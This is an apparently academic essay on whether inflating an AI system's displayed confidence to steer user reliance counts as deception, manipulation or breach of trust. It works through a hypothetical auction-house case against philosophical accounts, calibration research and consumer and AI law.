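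The auction house can illustrate this, though the example is not theirs. A cataloguer knows that half of the 90% figures are genuine and that the house has raised the other half from 80%, but she can't tell which are which. She correctly calculates that 85% of these answers are right. Entering "Baroque" therefore has an expected cost of £15, which is less than the specialist's £16, so she doesn't call the specialist. For a painting whose real estimate is 80%, that is the wrong decision, and an honest figure would have prevented it. But she believed nothing false, and the designer got the response he wanted by relying on her good reasoning.

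He changed her credences as well as her actions. If he had honestly said 80%, she would have been almost certain that the estimate was not 90%, but now she thinks there is an even chance that it is. Anyone who counts a less accurate credence as being misled can call this deception without mentioning the specialist.

Krstić later took this approach. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he writes that he first treated deception as a kind of manipulation, but that arguments by Don Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte changed his mind. Elsewhere, he argues that the manipulation and functional accounts, unlike signalling accounts, can both explain deception without signals. He prefers the functional account because philosophers still have no satisfactory definition of manipulation.

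Krstić gives his own version in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024). A person engages in deception if and only if the function of her behaviour is to mislead, meaning to cause a false belief or a less accurate credence. She need not intend to mislead anyone. Krstić separates this function from the result it brings about. A hog-nosed snake that plays dead deters predators by misleading them. Playing dead is deception because its function is to mislead, while deterring predators is the result that explains why the snake deceives.

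The distinction matters most in Krstić's example of a con artist who invents a dead uncle in Nigeria and asks for money to cover a transfer fee. The victim might see through the story and send the money out of pity, in which case the con artist gets what he wanted but deceives nobody. Another victim might believe the story but have no money to send, and she is deceived even though she does nothing. This second case conflicts with Birch's definition, under which a signal can't be deceptive if the receiver doesn't respond. For people, Krstić's verdict on the second victim seems clearly right, since she would have good reason to complain even if the con artist gained nothing.

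Both cases could also arise at the auction house. A cataloguer who knows that the real estimate is 80% might enter "Baroque" anyway because she feels sorry for the designer, whose project needs good usage figures. The display has led her to rely on the system, but she has not been deceived. Another cataloguer might believe the 90%, and so be misled about the system, but never rely on it because the owner withdraws the painting from sale before she can enter anything.

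### A designer who doesn't know why the display works

On the functional account, we don't need to settle whether a designer intends a false belief or only foresees it. Suppose he tests ten versions of the display on his staff and keeps the one that produces the most reliance, without asking why it works. It works by making literal readers more confident than they should be. Krstić follows a theory on which a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread or outlast its rivals. This version beat the others by misleading people, so its function is to mislead, even though the designer never thought about anyone's beliefs.

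Krstić gives a comparable human case from Renaissance Venice, where women dilated their pupils with an extract of the plant belladonna. They knew this made them look more attractive, but they had no way of knowing why. Krstić's explanation is that it gave the false impression that they were sexually aroused. He calls the women deceptive but not deceitful, because he reserves "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead. The designer who merely kept the most effective display would also be deceptive but not deceitful.

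This result depends on the display's history. If a designer invents an adjustment and installs it the next day, without selecting it from a set of alternatives, and wants only reliance, it is harder to say where the function of misleading would come from. Krstić could reply that the general practice of exaggerating figures has long worked because people believe them, much as he explains job candidates' behaviour by what has succeeded with hiring committees. But the verdict then depends on whether this adjustment counts as a new device or as another instance of an old one.

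The account also depends on choosing the right step in a chain of effects. Krstić says that the function of a heart is to beat and that the circulation of blood is only a result, whereas Artiga and Paternotte say that its function is to pump blood. If more distant effects could be functions, a designer might claim that his display's function was to produce reliance and that misleading people was only the means. Krstić's rule blocks this claim, because if someone secures practical interests by misleading people, then misleading is the function. The rule is sensible, but the function can't simply be the first effect, since the display has to show digits before it can mislead anyone.

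The account may also count too many people as deceivers. Krstić includes a television presenter who wears make-up to look younger and has never thought of this as misleading his viewers. He anticipates the objection that his argument is circular, since he uses such cases to support his theory and the theory to classify the cases. He replies that the accounts by Skyrms and Birch also classify them as deception. That agreement gives him less support than it seems to, because Birch presents biological deception as a technical term and says that a mismatch with ordinary usage would not trouble him. His definition was never meant to settle what counts as deceiving a person. Artiga and Paternotte offer Krstić better support, since they want one account for people and animals, partly because it can be hard to tell whether a monkey acts intentionally.

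Krstić accepts that some of these deceivers are blameless, including the women who used belladonna. By the same reasoning, showing that a display functions to mislead would not be enough to show that its designer did wrong. The designer would be much easier to blame if he had kept using the display after receiving complaints that users took its number literally.

### What the accounts say about the three readers

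When the screen shows 90%, the literal reader believes it, the discounting reader's credence rises from 0.71 to the correct 0.80, and the threshold reader accepts the answer only to avoid writing a justification. The table is based on the assumptions that most of the 90% figures these readers have seen elsewhere were honest, and that the auction house kept its adjustment because it worked on literal readers. The literal and discounting readers can call the specialist, but the threshold reader cannot.

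| Account | Literal reader | Discounting reader | Threshold reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcy and Nowicki | Deceived | Not deceived | Deceived |
| Skyrms, with harm to the receiver | Deceived | Not deceived | Not deceived |
| Birch | Deceived | Not deceived | Not deceived |
| Krstić | Deceived | Deceived about the estimate, if she takes 90% to be the estimate | Deceived about the estimate, if she forms a false belief about it |

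On the first three accounts, the discounting reader isn't deceived, because her behaviour doesn't change. She expects a loss of £29 from an unchecked entry when the screen shows 80% and £20 when it shows 90%, so she pays the specialist £16 either way.

Under Searcy and Nowicki's definition, the threshold reader is deceived because entering "Baroque" benefits the designer and would be appropriate if the estimate were 90%. Neither fact is her reason for entering it, but their definition doesn't depend on her reason, while Birch's does. Accepting the answer saves her from writing a justification in the actual situation, whatever the system estimated, so the display doesn't exploit a response that belongs to some other situation. On Skyrms's account she isn't harmed, since "Baroque" is the better entry at the real estimate of 80%.

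Krstić's verdict on her depends partly on her colleagues. In an auction house staffed entirely by threshold readers, the adjustment would survive because it triggered the software's rule, not because it misled anyone. If a reader there concluded that the system was 90% sure, that mistake would not be part of the display's function. If the adjustment survives because it misleads literal readers, the same mistake counts as deception. Krstić likewise says that the snake still deceives when the animal it fools is not a predator. It seems odd for the verdict on her to depend on how other people read the screen, but the alternative is to rely on the designer's intentions, and he may not have had her in mind.

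The economist Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) separates three things that these definitions tend to combine. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, whether it deceives depends on its effect on beliefs, and whether it does damage depends on its consequences. If people generally understand the figure on the screen to be the system's estimate, the adjusted 90% is a lie to all three readers. It deceives the literal reader and damages her department, which loses £4 on average. It may deceive the discounting reader about the estimate, but it costs her nothing.

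A threshold reader who forms no view about the estimate is lied to, but the lie neither deceives nor damages her. If the display had shown 80%, she would have entered "Renaissance", which is right for one such painting in five. Because it shows 90%, she enters "Baroque", which is right for four in five. The display has a large effect on her, but Sobel's distinctions treat that effect as a consequence of the lie rather than as deception, and in her case the consequence is good. This seems a better description than calling her deceived just because the display changed her answer.

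### Nudges and threats

If changing someone's actions were enough for deception, every successful threat would deceive. A manager might tell the cataloguer that she will lose her bonus if she overrides the AI again. She then enters "Baroque" while still thinking that the painting is from the Renaissance, and she understands what is happening. Nudges can also change actions without creating a false belief. If people are told that the AI's answer is already ticked on the form, more of them will probably leave it ticked, but they need not be mistaken about anything.

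Krstić and Saville's condition that the manipulation be covert would exclude both cases, along with much ordinary manipulation. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) gives an example in which lazy Dan tells John that a maths problem is too hard for Dan but that John could surely solve it in no time. John knows that he has a weakness for flattery and solves the problem anyway. Dan has manipulated him openly, and John is not mistaken about what Dan is doing.

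Covertness alone doesn't make an influence deceptive, though. Suppose the designer discovers that people accept more answers when the "accept" button is on the right, and he moves it there without telling anyone. This covertly changes what they do, but they are still right about what the button does and what the system estimates. Calling this deception would leave no useful difference between a misleading screen and a cleverly arranged one. Krstić and Saville don't have to call it deception, since their claim that deception is a kind of manipulation doesn't imply that all covert manipulation is deceptive. But they then need a further condition to distinguish the deceptive kind.

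Exploitation, in Birch's sense, better separates a threat from a bluff. Giving in to a genuine threat benefits the person threatened in the actual situation, so the threat doesn't deceive. If the manager is bluffing and has no power over bonuses, giving in would be beneficial only if she had that power, and the bluff makes it seem more likely that she does. Putting the button on the right doesn't exploit people in this sense if they press it merely because it is nearer. But if the software had always put the button there for answers that a specialist had checked, people might accept more readily because they had learned that those answers were safe. Moving the button there for an unchecked answer would then exploit what they had learned.

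By the same reasoning, a small change to the software could cause the threshold reader to be deceived. The rule currently depends on the displayed figure, so she must justify overriding the system when the screen shows 90%. If the rule depended on the system's own estimate of 80% instead, she would not have to justify overriding it, but the adjusted figure would make her think she did. She would then enter "Baroque" to avoid work that the rule didn't require. Her credence in Baroque would still be 0.45, but the display would influence her through her false belief that she had to write a justification.

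The exploitation reply answers the objection, but only because it no longer treats a change in action as enough for deception. Birch's definition requires the signal to make a non-actual situation more probable from the receiver's standpoint. This condition is close to a false belief, even if a firefly can meet it.

People can come close to the firefly's position. A cataloguer who has worked for years with a display that showed the AI's real estimates might fall into the habit of accepting any answer marked 90% or more without looking at the canvas or thinking about what the figure means. When the house starts showing 80% estimates as 90%, she accepts answers she would have checked before, and she forms no opinion about the estimate or the painting. Her case meets Birch's conditions, since she accepts these answers only because doing so used to benefit her when the estimate really was 90%.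 Artiga and Paternotte's account may fit her as well, since Birch reads them as leaning towards the view that a misinformative state can be something less than a belief.

Krstić's definition requires a false belief or a less accurate credence, so it covers her only if her habit of treating every 90% as safe counts as either. There is a good case that it does, because if she learned that the figure had really been 80%, she would go back to checking the canvas and would probably say the house had deceived her. If the threshold reader learned the same thing, she would keep entering "Baroque", because the software would still ask her for a justification.

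## Is steering reliance manipulation or a breach of trust instead?

Perhaps the designer does not deceive the cataloguer who enters "Baroque" only to avoid writing a justification, but she could still complain that he manipulates her or abuses her trust. Some philosophers would say that he also manipulates cataloguers who do acquire false beliefs, because they think some ways of causing a false belief are manipulation rather than deception.

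### Convincing people and causing beliefs

In 2018, Cohen distinguished two definitions of deception that are easy to confuse: intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood, and intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. He accepts only the first. In his main example, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows that people associate blue with calm. The public then falsely believes that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. A seller may also lead buyers to overvalue a house by making it smell of fresh pine. Colours and smells aren't statements, so neither the company nor the seller has told anyone anything false. Cohen concludes that they manipulate people without deceiving them.

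In his view, a deceiver gives false information to a victim whose judgement is working normally, while a manipulator interferes with how that judgement works, for example by exploiting a bias. True statements can do this. Suppose one shop announces a 3% surcharge for paying by card, and another describes the same prices as a discount for cash. Both descriptions are accurate, but most people conclude that the second shop is cheaper.

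A designer could also increase reliance without changing any figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate. The auction house's screen could likewise describe the system as right about four such paintings in five or as wrong about one in five. If the first wording led more cataloguers to follow the advice, the designer would have increased reliance with a true statement, which on Cohen's account would be manipulation at most.

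The literal reader, by contrast, believes that the system's estimate is 90% because the screen shows the adjusted 90%. Cohen requires the falsehood to cause the false belief directly, meaning that the victim takes the falsehood to justify the belief. The figure meets this requirement, so the display is deceptive for the literal reader even under his narrow definition.

Suppose instead that the designer has noticed that some cataloguers accept any answer whose figure begins with a nine, without considering what the figure means. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) describes a similar trick at a photocopier. People are more likely to let someone go ahead of them in the queue when given a reason, and "because I have to make some copies" works as well as a real one. The request contains nothing false, but Cohen considers it manipulative because it only looks like it gives a reason.

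High confidence may sometimes work in the same way. That would fit the follow-up experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which a constant marker helped people about as much as the fitted function did, though the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

Unlike the request at the photocopier, the designer's figure is false. But if a cataloguer reacts to the nine without forming a view about the estimate, the figure doesn't convince her of anything, so on Cohen's account the designer manipulates her. The designer deceives a colleague who believes the same figure. The designer could also do both to one person, if she believes that the estimate is 90% and seeing the nine stops her from examining the canvas.

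### Disputes about the boundary

Cohen's rule has some odd results. He imagines A telling B a falsehood too implausible for B to accept on A's word. B reasons that A would not risk saying such a thing unless it were true, and so believes it, as A had planned. Cohen says A has not deceived B, because the direct cause of the belief was B's misjudgement of how bold A is. That is hard to accept, since A has made B believe a lie by telling it. A cataloguer at the auction house might likewise find 90% implausible for such a badly damaged painting, but believe it because she thinks no company would dare display so high a figure without good grounds. If the designer had counted on this, it would be strange to say he had not deceived her about the estimate.

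Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, agrees that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception, and thinks this is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he argues that Cohen's definition excludes clear cases of deception, and he defines deception in terms of evidence. An evidence-based definition can account for the bold liar, because a risky statement is some evidence for its own truth, so A has given B misleading evidence. It can also explain why the blue pills seem innocent. If blue just makes people think of calm, the colour is no evidence that a pill is strong. But if drug companies had generally kept blue for their strongest tranquillisers, the colour would be evidence of strength, and a company that sold weak blue pills would be misleading its customers.

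Defenders of the traditional definition reject the boundary between manipulation and deception. According to one argument for the boundary, compromising someone's reasoning is manipulation and not deception, while exposing her to misleading evidence that justifies her false belief is deception and not manipulation. But a designer can do both at once. Suppose he prints "90%" in large red digits, which distract a cataloguer from a small note explaining that the house has raised the figure. Her false belief about the estimate has two causes, a misleading figure and impaired attention, so the argument implies both that he has deceived her and that he hasn't. It would be strange if adding the distraction stopped the misleading figure from being deception. The traditional definition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which trick worked, but it also has to count the drug company as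 a deceiver if the company meant buyers to think its pills were stronger.

Cohen (2023) argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. In his example of deception without manipulation, Smith is waiting at a street corner in a bad mood when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says "No clue!" to get rid of him. Cohen doesn't count this as manipulation because a manipulator needs some grasp of how to influence his victim's mind, and Smith pays no attention to the passer-by's mind.

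In Cohen's example of manipulation without deception, Nicole needs a shelf and asks her neighbour Isaac for help. Isaac is recovering from a stroke and feels worthless, and she knows he used to take pride in his carpentry. He thinks she has come for help with the shelf, but her real aim is to help him. Cohen does not think she deceives him, because she does need a shelf and neighbours don't owe each other a full account of their motives.

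By this standard, two designers who both display 90% might be doing different things. One raises the figure because low numbers look bad in sales demonstrations, and gives no thought to the people who will read it. He resembles Smith. The other trains a model on thousands of responses, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, and displays the number that the model predicts will get people to use the advice. If his users believe the number, he both deceives and manipulates them.

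Another of Cohen's characters, Larry, makes up believable stories for his own enjoyment and doesn't care what effect they have. Cohen counts him as a deceiver because he knowingly tells falsehoods where people expect the truth. If that is right, a designer who doesn't care what cataloguers believe could still be deceiving them. But the example fits poorly with Cohen's earlier definition, which requires the deceiver to intend to convince someone.

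Manipulation can also be open. Cohen mentions open-label placebos, which seem to help patients even when doctors explain that the pills are placebos. An auction house could similarly tell cataloguers that it had raised a figure from 80% to 90% to draw their attention to the advice. If seeing 90% still led them to look at the painting again, the higher figure would be influencing them without deceiving anyone.

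The classification matters morally to Cohen, who thinks deception is normally worse than manipulation. In his view, people have a duty not to communicate falsehoods but at most a weaker duty to ensure others judge well, and much everyday manipulation, such as smiling to ease a conversation, needs no excuse. *Deceiving versus manipulating* points out the awkward consequence that much of what now happens on the internet would be morally better than old-fashioned deception. Fallis's definition does not support that ranking. At the auction house, a designer who used a reflex to get wrong attributions into the catalogue could hardly defend himself by saying nobody had believed his number.

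### Correcting a bias

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for example, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person thinks she has most reason to do. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn to make his preference count for more than it should. He manipulates her even though she already knew what he wanted and has learned nothing false.

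Few people have ideal beliefs, so Noggle adds that manipulation means trying to move someone further from the ideal than she already is. This counts in favor of a designer who wants to correct a bias, since the adjusted 90% raises a discounting reader's credence that the painting is Baroque to where it should be. In later work, which Cohen quotes, Noggle asks whether the influencer is "trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making situation". This designer is trying to improve the reader's situation, at least for judging the painting.

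However, if she takes the same figure to be the system's estimate, she forms a false belief about that estimate. Noggle counts lying as a form of manipulation, so the designer needs a reason to disregard this effect. The designer might say that the estimate is only a detail. Cohen allows something similar when people have to misreport details to convey the truth. He cites an official who wrote the minutes of the British War Cabinet in the Second World War and recorded what he judged ministers had meant rather than what they had said. One general often said "China" when he meant Russia. The official's minutes conveyed the discussion more accurately by departing from the words spoken.

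Cohen makes this exception only if the true details would give listeners a false overall picture, and if those listeners want the picture rather than the details. He also assumes that some false belief is unavoidable. The adjusted 90% probably doesn't meet all these conditions. The designer could leave the figure at 80% and add that about four in five such answers are correct. If that brought a reader who discounts the figure to the right credence, the false 90% would be unnecessary. Cataloguers may also care about the estimate itself, for instance to compare two systems.

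Pruss (2023), in *Defining deceit*, suggests another case in which aiming at a false belief may be innocent. Alice thinks Bob is to blame for something terrible. Someone who knows Bob didn't do it can't convince her of that, but might be able to show her that her evidence supports a less mistaken conclusion. Pruss doubts that this would be deceit, even if the new conclusion is also false. This comparison helps the designer only a little, because the person correcting Alice uses evidence she already has, whereas the designer corrects the cataloguer's credence by giving her false evidence.

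Cohen thinks that an act can be manipulative even if it leaves the person better off. In one example, Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and plans to follow it himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives the advice without enthusiasm to keep her from guessing his plans and rejecting it. Cohen considers this manipulative. Noggle could reply that Michael is only keeping an irrelevant influence out of her decision, like the organiser of a wine tasting who hides the labels.

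That reply is reasonable where hiding something would remove the bias, but correcting some biases would require showing a false figure. In Li and Steyvers's dots experiment, some participants apparently took high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong. A person with average baseline trust and a slope one standard deviation below the mean would have to see a confidence of about 33% to reach a credence of 80%. Michael tells Rachel nothing false, whereas a designer who showed this person 33% would be telling her that, by the system's own estimate, its answer was probably wrong.

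Noggle's account also bears on the threshold reader, who enters "Baroque" to save herself some writing. If she thinks she ought to enter what she believes but gives in to the easier option, the designer has tempted her, and Noggle counts temptation as manipulation of desire. If she judges that the justification isn't worth her time, her desires are as they should be. Noggle might then say that the designer had maneuvered her, his preferred term for changing people's circumstances rather than their psychology. He compares the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. Cohen objects that this line is difficult to maintain, and that discussions of manipulation now commonly include influence through the design of choices. Whatever we call it, she can complain that she was entitled to override the system without writing anything, because its real estimate was 80% and the software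 required a justification only from 85% upwards.

### Numbers fitted to the user

A designer can aim at reliance without showing a false figure. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tried to explain why people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated confidence numbers. They assume that a rational person will never rely less on the AI's advice when its confidence, or her own, is higher. They prove that such a person may be unable to make the best decisions with calibrated numbers, because such numbers can be right on average but wrong for the cases she already doubts.

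Suppose, for example, that the system displays 80% for half of the paintings and 90% for the rest. Before she sees the figure, the cataloguer is doubtful that the painting is Baroque for half of each group and confident that it is for the other half. The table shows how many of the paintings are actually Baroque.

| Her own view | Display of 80% | Display of 90% | All paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
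| Doubtful | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Confident | 74% | 98% | 86% |
| Both together | 80% | 90% | 85% |

The display is perfectly calibrated, and her own confidence is also somewhat informative, since a slightly larger share of the paintings she is confident about are Baroque. As before, a wrong entry costs £100 and a specialist costs £16, so she should enter "Baroque" unchecked only if the chance that it is right is at least 84%. When she is doubtful, this means accepting the answer at 80% and calling the specialist at 90%, which no sensible reader would guess. If she never relies less on the display when it shows higher confidence, her best rule is to accept only when she is confident and the display shows 90%. This costs an average of £12.50 per painting, compared with £12 for the best possible rule.

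Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that the AI's confidence should be aligned with the user's. Let h be her own confidence that the painting is Baroque before she sees the display, and b the displayed probability that it is. The display is perfectly aligned if

P(Baroque | h, b) ≤ P(Baroque | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

In other words, if her confidence and the displayed confidence are both at least as high for one group of paintings as for another, the first group must contain at least as large a share of Baroque paintings. With such a display, she can make the best decisions without ever having to rely less on higher confidence.

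Alignment concerns only the order of the numbers, so it doesn't guarantee calibration. If the auction house put an aligned display through its adjustment function, which raises the figures but keeps them in order, the display would still be aligned. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore define a stricter standard, human-aligned calibration, which requires both alignment and calibration. They recommend it for high-stakes uses, where numbers should be interpretable as well as useful.

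One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the display separately for each level of the user's confidence. When the cataloguer is doubtful, the system would show 86% instead of 80% and 82% instead of 90%. When she is confident, it would show 74% and 98% respectively. She could then accept every answer displayed at 84% or more, which would reduce her average cost to £12.

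The designer raised the stated confidence from 80% to 86% to improve the user's reliance, but he has not misled her about how often such answers are right, because 86% of the answers she sees with that figure are correct. The system used her opinion as additional evidence, and 86% is its new estimate. He should still tell her that the figure already takes her view into account. If she treats it as an independent opinion and adds her own confidence to it, she will count the same evidence twice.

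Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also found, in data from four tasks, that people tended to make better decisions on tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. Because they compared different tasks, this doesn't show that alignment caused the better decisions.

In a later paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study how quickly someone could learn when to rely on an AI. They measure learning by regret, the total benefit a learner loses over T decisions compared with the best possible rule. In the hardest cases, expected regret grows at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep expected regret to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), which doesn't depend on |B|.

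Alignment helps because the learner needs only one cut-off for each level of her own confidence. With ten such levels and a hundred possible displayed confidence values, she has to learn ten cut-offs instead of the right response to each of a thousand combinations. The learner in the proofs is an algorithm that finds out the right answer after every decision, so cataloguers who seldom learn a painting's true period would find the cut-offs harder to learn.

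Perfect alignment in this paper again depends on the order of the figures, and a person who has learned a cut-off can use the figure without believing it is a probability. The auction house could therefore try to steer reliance with an aligned but uncalibrated figure, labelled as a score from 0 to 100, without saying anything false.

### Trust and betrayal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what deception is from whether it is wrong, and trust has a part in answers to both. Carson describes lying as inviting people to trust and rely on a statement while betraying that trust. The philosophers Alan Strudler and Paul Faulkner hold that deceit is wrong because it breaches trust. Cohen describes a common view that people can deceive only where they have warranted the truth, which roughly means they have given others an assurance to rely on.

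This explains much of what seems wrong with the adjusted 90%. The auction house invites cataloguers to rely on the figure by labelling it as the probability that an answer is correct, while knowing that it is not that probability. Philosophers disagree about whether such an assurance covers only what people assert or also what they imply or convey by gestures. Cohen argues that it does not generally extend to their motives, because having to reveal those would violate their privacy. The designer may therefore be entitled to keep quiet about wanting more reliance, but his silence about altering the figure is harder to justify. Carson, whom Cohen quotes, holds that withholding information can be deception where there is "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide it.

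Betrayal of trust doesn't work as a definition of deception, though. A spy can deceive an enemy who trusts nobody by leaving a forged map where the enemy will find it. People can also betray trust without deceiving anyone. Suppose the auction house sincerely promises not to tell managers how often each cataloguer overrides the AI, and a year later starts telling them, with everyone's knowledge. It has broken its promise but deceived nobody. Many deceptions may be wrong because they breach trust, but the breach isn't what makes them deceptions.

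The cataloguer who glances at "90%", feels surer and moves on forms no view about the system's estimate, but she may still have a false belief, depending partly on what trust is. Some philosophers think that trusting someone involves believing that they are trustworthy. If so, and if she trusts the auction house to report estimates honestly, she believes something false about the house. A designer who uses the false figure to maintain that belief meets the traditional definition of deception, which includes causing someone to keep a false belief.

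Others think that people can trust without having such a belief, which seems possible if trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability. A new cataloguer might decide to rely on the auction house's figures without having any opinion about whether it reports them honestly. If the house inflates the figures, it exploits her willingness to depend on it without giving her a false belief. She could reasonably say that the house betrayed her, even though it did not deceive her on the traditional definition.

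Even if trust is a belief, unearned trust need not be a false belief. A cataloguer may trust the AI to be right about paintings, or trust its makers to report its estimates honestly. If the 90% makes her more willing to believe the AI, her new belief that its advice is usually right could be true, because a system that is right eight times in ten may deserve more trust than she used to give it. But if the makers have altered the figure, her belief that they report the AI's estimates honestly is false. A questionnaire that measures only how much she trusts "the AI" could not distinguish these beliefs.

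This may help explain why inflated confidence in Li and colleagues' photograph experiment raised reliance but had no clear effect on reported trust. Participants may have assumed from the start that the figures were reported honestly, and so followed higher ones more often. Inflating the figures would then have exploited trust they already had. A designer could use this to increase reliance without making anyone trust the system more. If users discovered the adjustment and stopped believing accurate figures too, some of the harm might fall on designers who report confidence honestly.

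## How do the law and AI research define deception?

Courts, regulators and people who test AI systems have to decide what counts as deceptive even though philosophers disagree about belief, intention and manipulation. Most of their definitions require both something false or misleading and an effect on what people do.

Four legal tests are especially relevant. In English and US common law, the tort of deceit lets people sue over losses from a deliberate falsehood. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1983), explained in a policy statement when it treats a business practice as deceptive. Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), covers traders who mislead consumers. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that manipulate or deceive people.

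| Test | Does it require an actual false belief? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tort of deceit | Usually, but acting on a false statement can be enough | The speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care, and meant the victim to act on it; the victim did so and lost by it |
| FTC statement | No, the practice need only be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | A likely effect on the consumer's conduct |
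| Directive, Article 6 | No, it covers false information and anything likely to deceive the average consumer | A likely effect on a decision about a transaction |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, the aim of deceiving can be enough, and manipulative techniques need not deceive | A material distortion of behaviour, and significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely |

How a court would apply any of these tests to an adjusted confidence display is an open question.

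### Deceit and the need for a loss

Suppose the company that makes the auction house's system also sells it as an app to private buyers, and one buyer takes its figures literally. If the app shows its actual confidence of 80%, she pays a specialist £16 to check the painting. If it shows 90% instead, she buys without checking and loses £100 if the app is wrong.

To win a claim in deceit, she would have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that it meant her to act on the statement, and that she did so and lost money. American courts also require her reliance to be justified, which would be hard to show if she had heard that the company inflated its figures. A designer who defended himself by saying that he cared only about what users did would be conceding that he meant her to act on the statement. Wanting to help her would not excuse him either, because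 motive has been irrelevant in English law since the House of Lords decided *Derry v Peek* in 1889.

Her main difficulty would be showing a loss. If the system's 80% is calibrated, four in five buyers who skip the specialist after seeing the same false figure save £16. The fifth, whose painting turns out to be from the Renaissance, loses £84, which is the £100 mistake less the £16 she would have spent to avoid it.

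English law does not always require the victim to have believed the false statement. In *Hayward v Zurich Insurance* (2016), a man had exaggerated a back injury. His employer's insurer suspected this but settled his claim for about £135,000, partly because a judge might have believed him. Neighbours later reported that he had recovered long before the settlement, and the UK Supreme Court allowed the insurer to undo the settlement. The insurer had to show that the false statements had influenced its decision to settle, but not that it had believed them.

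The threshold reader at the auction house, who enters "Baroque" at 90% only to avoid writing a justification, is somewhat like the insurer, except that she responds to what the software does with a false statement rather than to what a judge might do with one. A court might not accept the comparison. Even if it did, she would have to show a loss, which would be difficult because "Baroque" is the better entry when the real estimate is 80%. But the insurer's case is good evidence against the view that legal deceit always works through the victim's false belief.

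### Likely effects on consumers

The FTC would not have to wait to learn which paintings were Baroque, because it asks whether a practice is likely to mislead. It finds injury wherever consumers would have chosen differently "but for the deception". All five buyers skipped a check they would otherwise have paid for, so all five may have suffered an injury under this test, including the four who saved money. The FTC also does not ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified, so the company would have trouble arguing that its buyers were better off without the specialist.

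A company doesn't have to answer for every misunderstanding, such as the belief of a few people that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC quotes from an earlier decision. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and a practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. So if people interpret a displayed figure differently, the company could not escape liability by showing that many users discounted it. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it, which counts against a designer who was counting on users to take the figure literally.

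The FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so it would presumably judge a confidence display aimed at clinicians by how clinicians understand probabilities.

The company might call the 90% an opinion or puffery, the legal term for harmless exaggeration. According to the FTC, an opinion is actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, and an expert's opinion generally counts as a statement of fact. Both rules count against the designer of an adjusted display, since the system made a different estimate and users consult it much as they would an expert. The FTC rejected the puffery defence even for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". The European Parliament and Council allowed exaggerated statements that are not meant to be taken literally. An exact figure labelled as the probability that an answer is correct is much less likely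 to qualify as puffery.

Explaining the adjustment would protect the company only if people noticed the explanation. The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. It doesn't object to every omission, though, even where more information would help. An app that showed only "Baroque" would not be deceptive merely because it left out the 80%.

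Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement, but the FTC (2016) restated the same test in a policy on advertising. The affected conduct need not be a purchase. One complaint cited in the 1983 statement concerned Volkswagen's inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which customers would follow after buying the car. A false figure that changes how someone uses an app she has already bought could therefore be material.

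The EU directive is narrower because its Article 6 covers only decisions about transactions, such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. If the auction house displayed 90% beside a painting it was selling and a member of the public bid because of it, the bid would clearly be such a decision. But a cataloguer choosing what to enter in her employer's catalogue is not acting as a consumer.

Article 6 goes further in another way. It treats a practice as misleading if it "contains false information and is therefore untruthful" and is likely to change the consumer's decision. Read literally, that does not require anyone to believe the information. A bidder who did not believe the 90% but expected other bidders to might still bid differently because of it. Article 6 also covers true information that is likely to deceive because of how the trader presents it. That could apply to a designer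 who displays an honest 80% without explanation because he knows a typical user will read it as 71%.

The European Parliament and Council also included a general test in Article 5, which can cover practices that involve nothing false. A practice is unfair if it breaches professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. This is the consumer rule closest to one about reliance alone, but it prohibits unfair practices in general, and deception is only one kind of unfairness.

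EU law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed and observant, but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair such a person's decisions. A trader therefore could not simply assume that the average consumer understands percentages as a statistician would.

### The AI Act's higher threshold

The AI Act applies to the auction house's staff because it covers the use of AI systems at work as well as their sale to consumers. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

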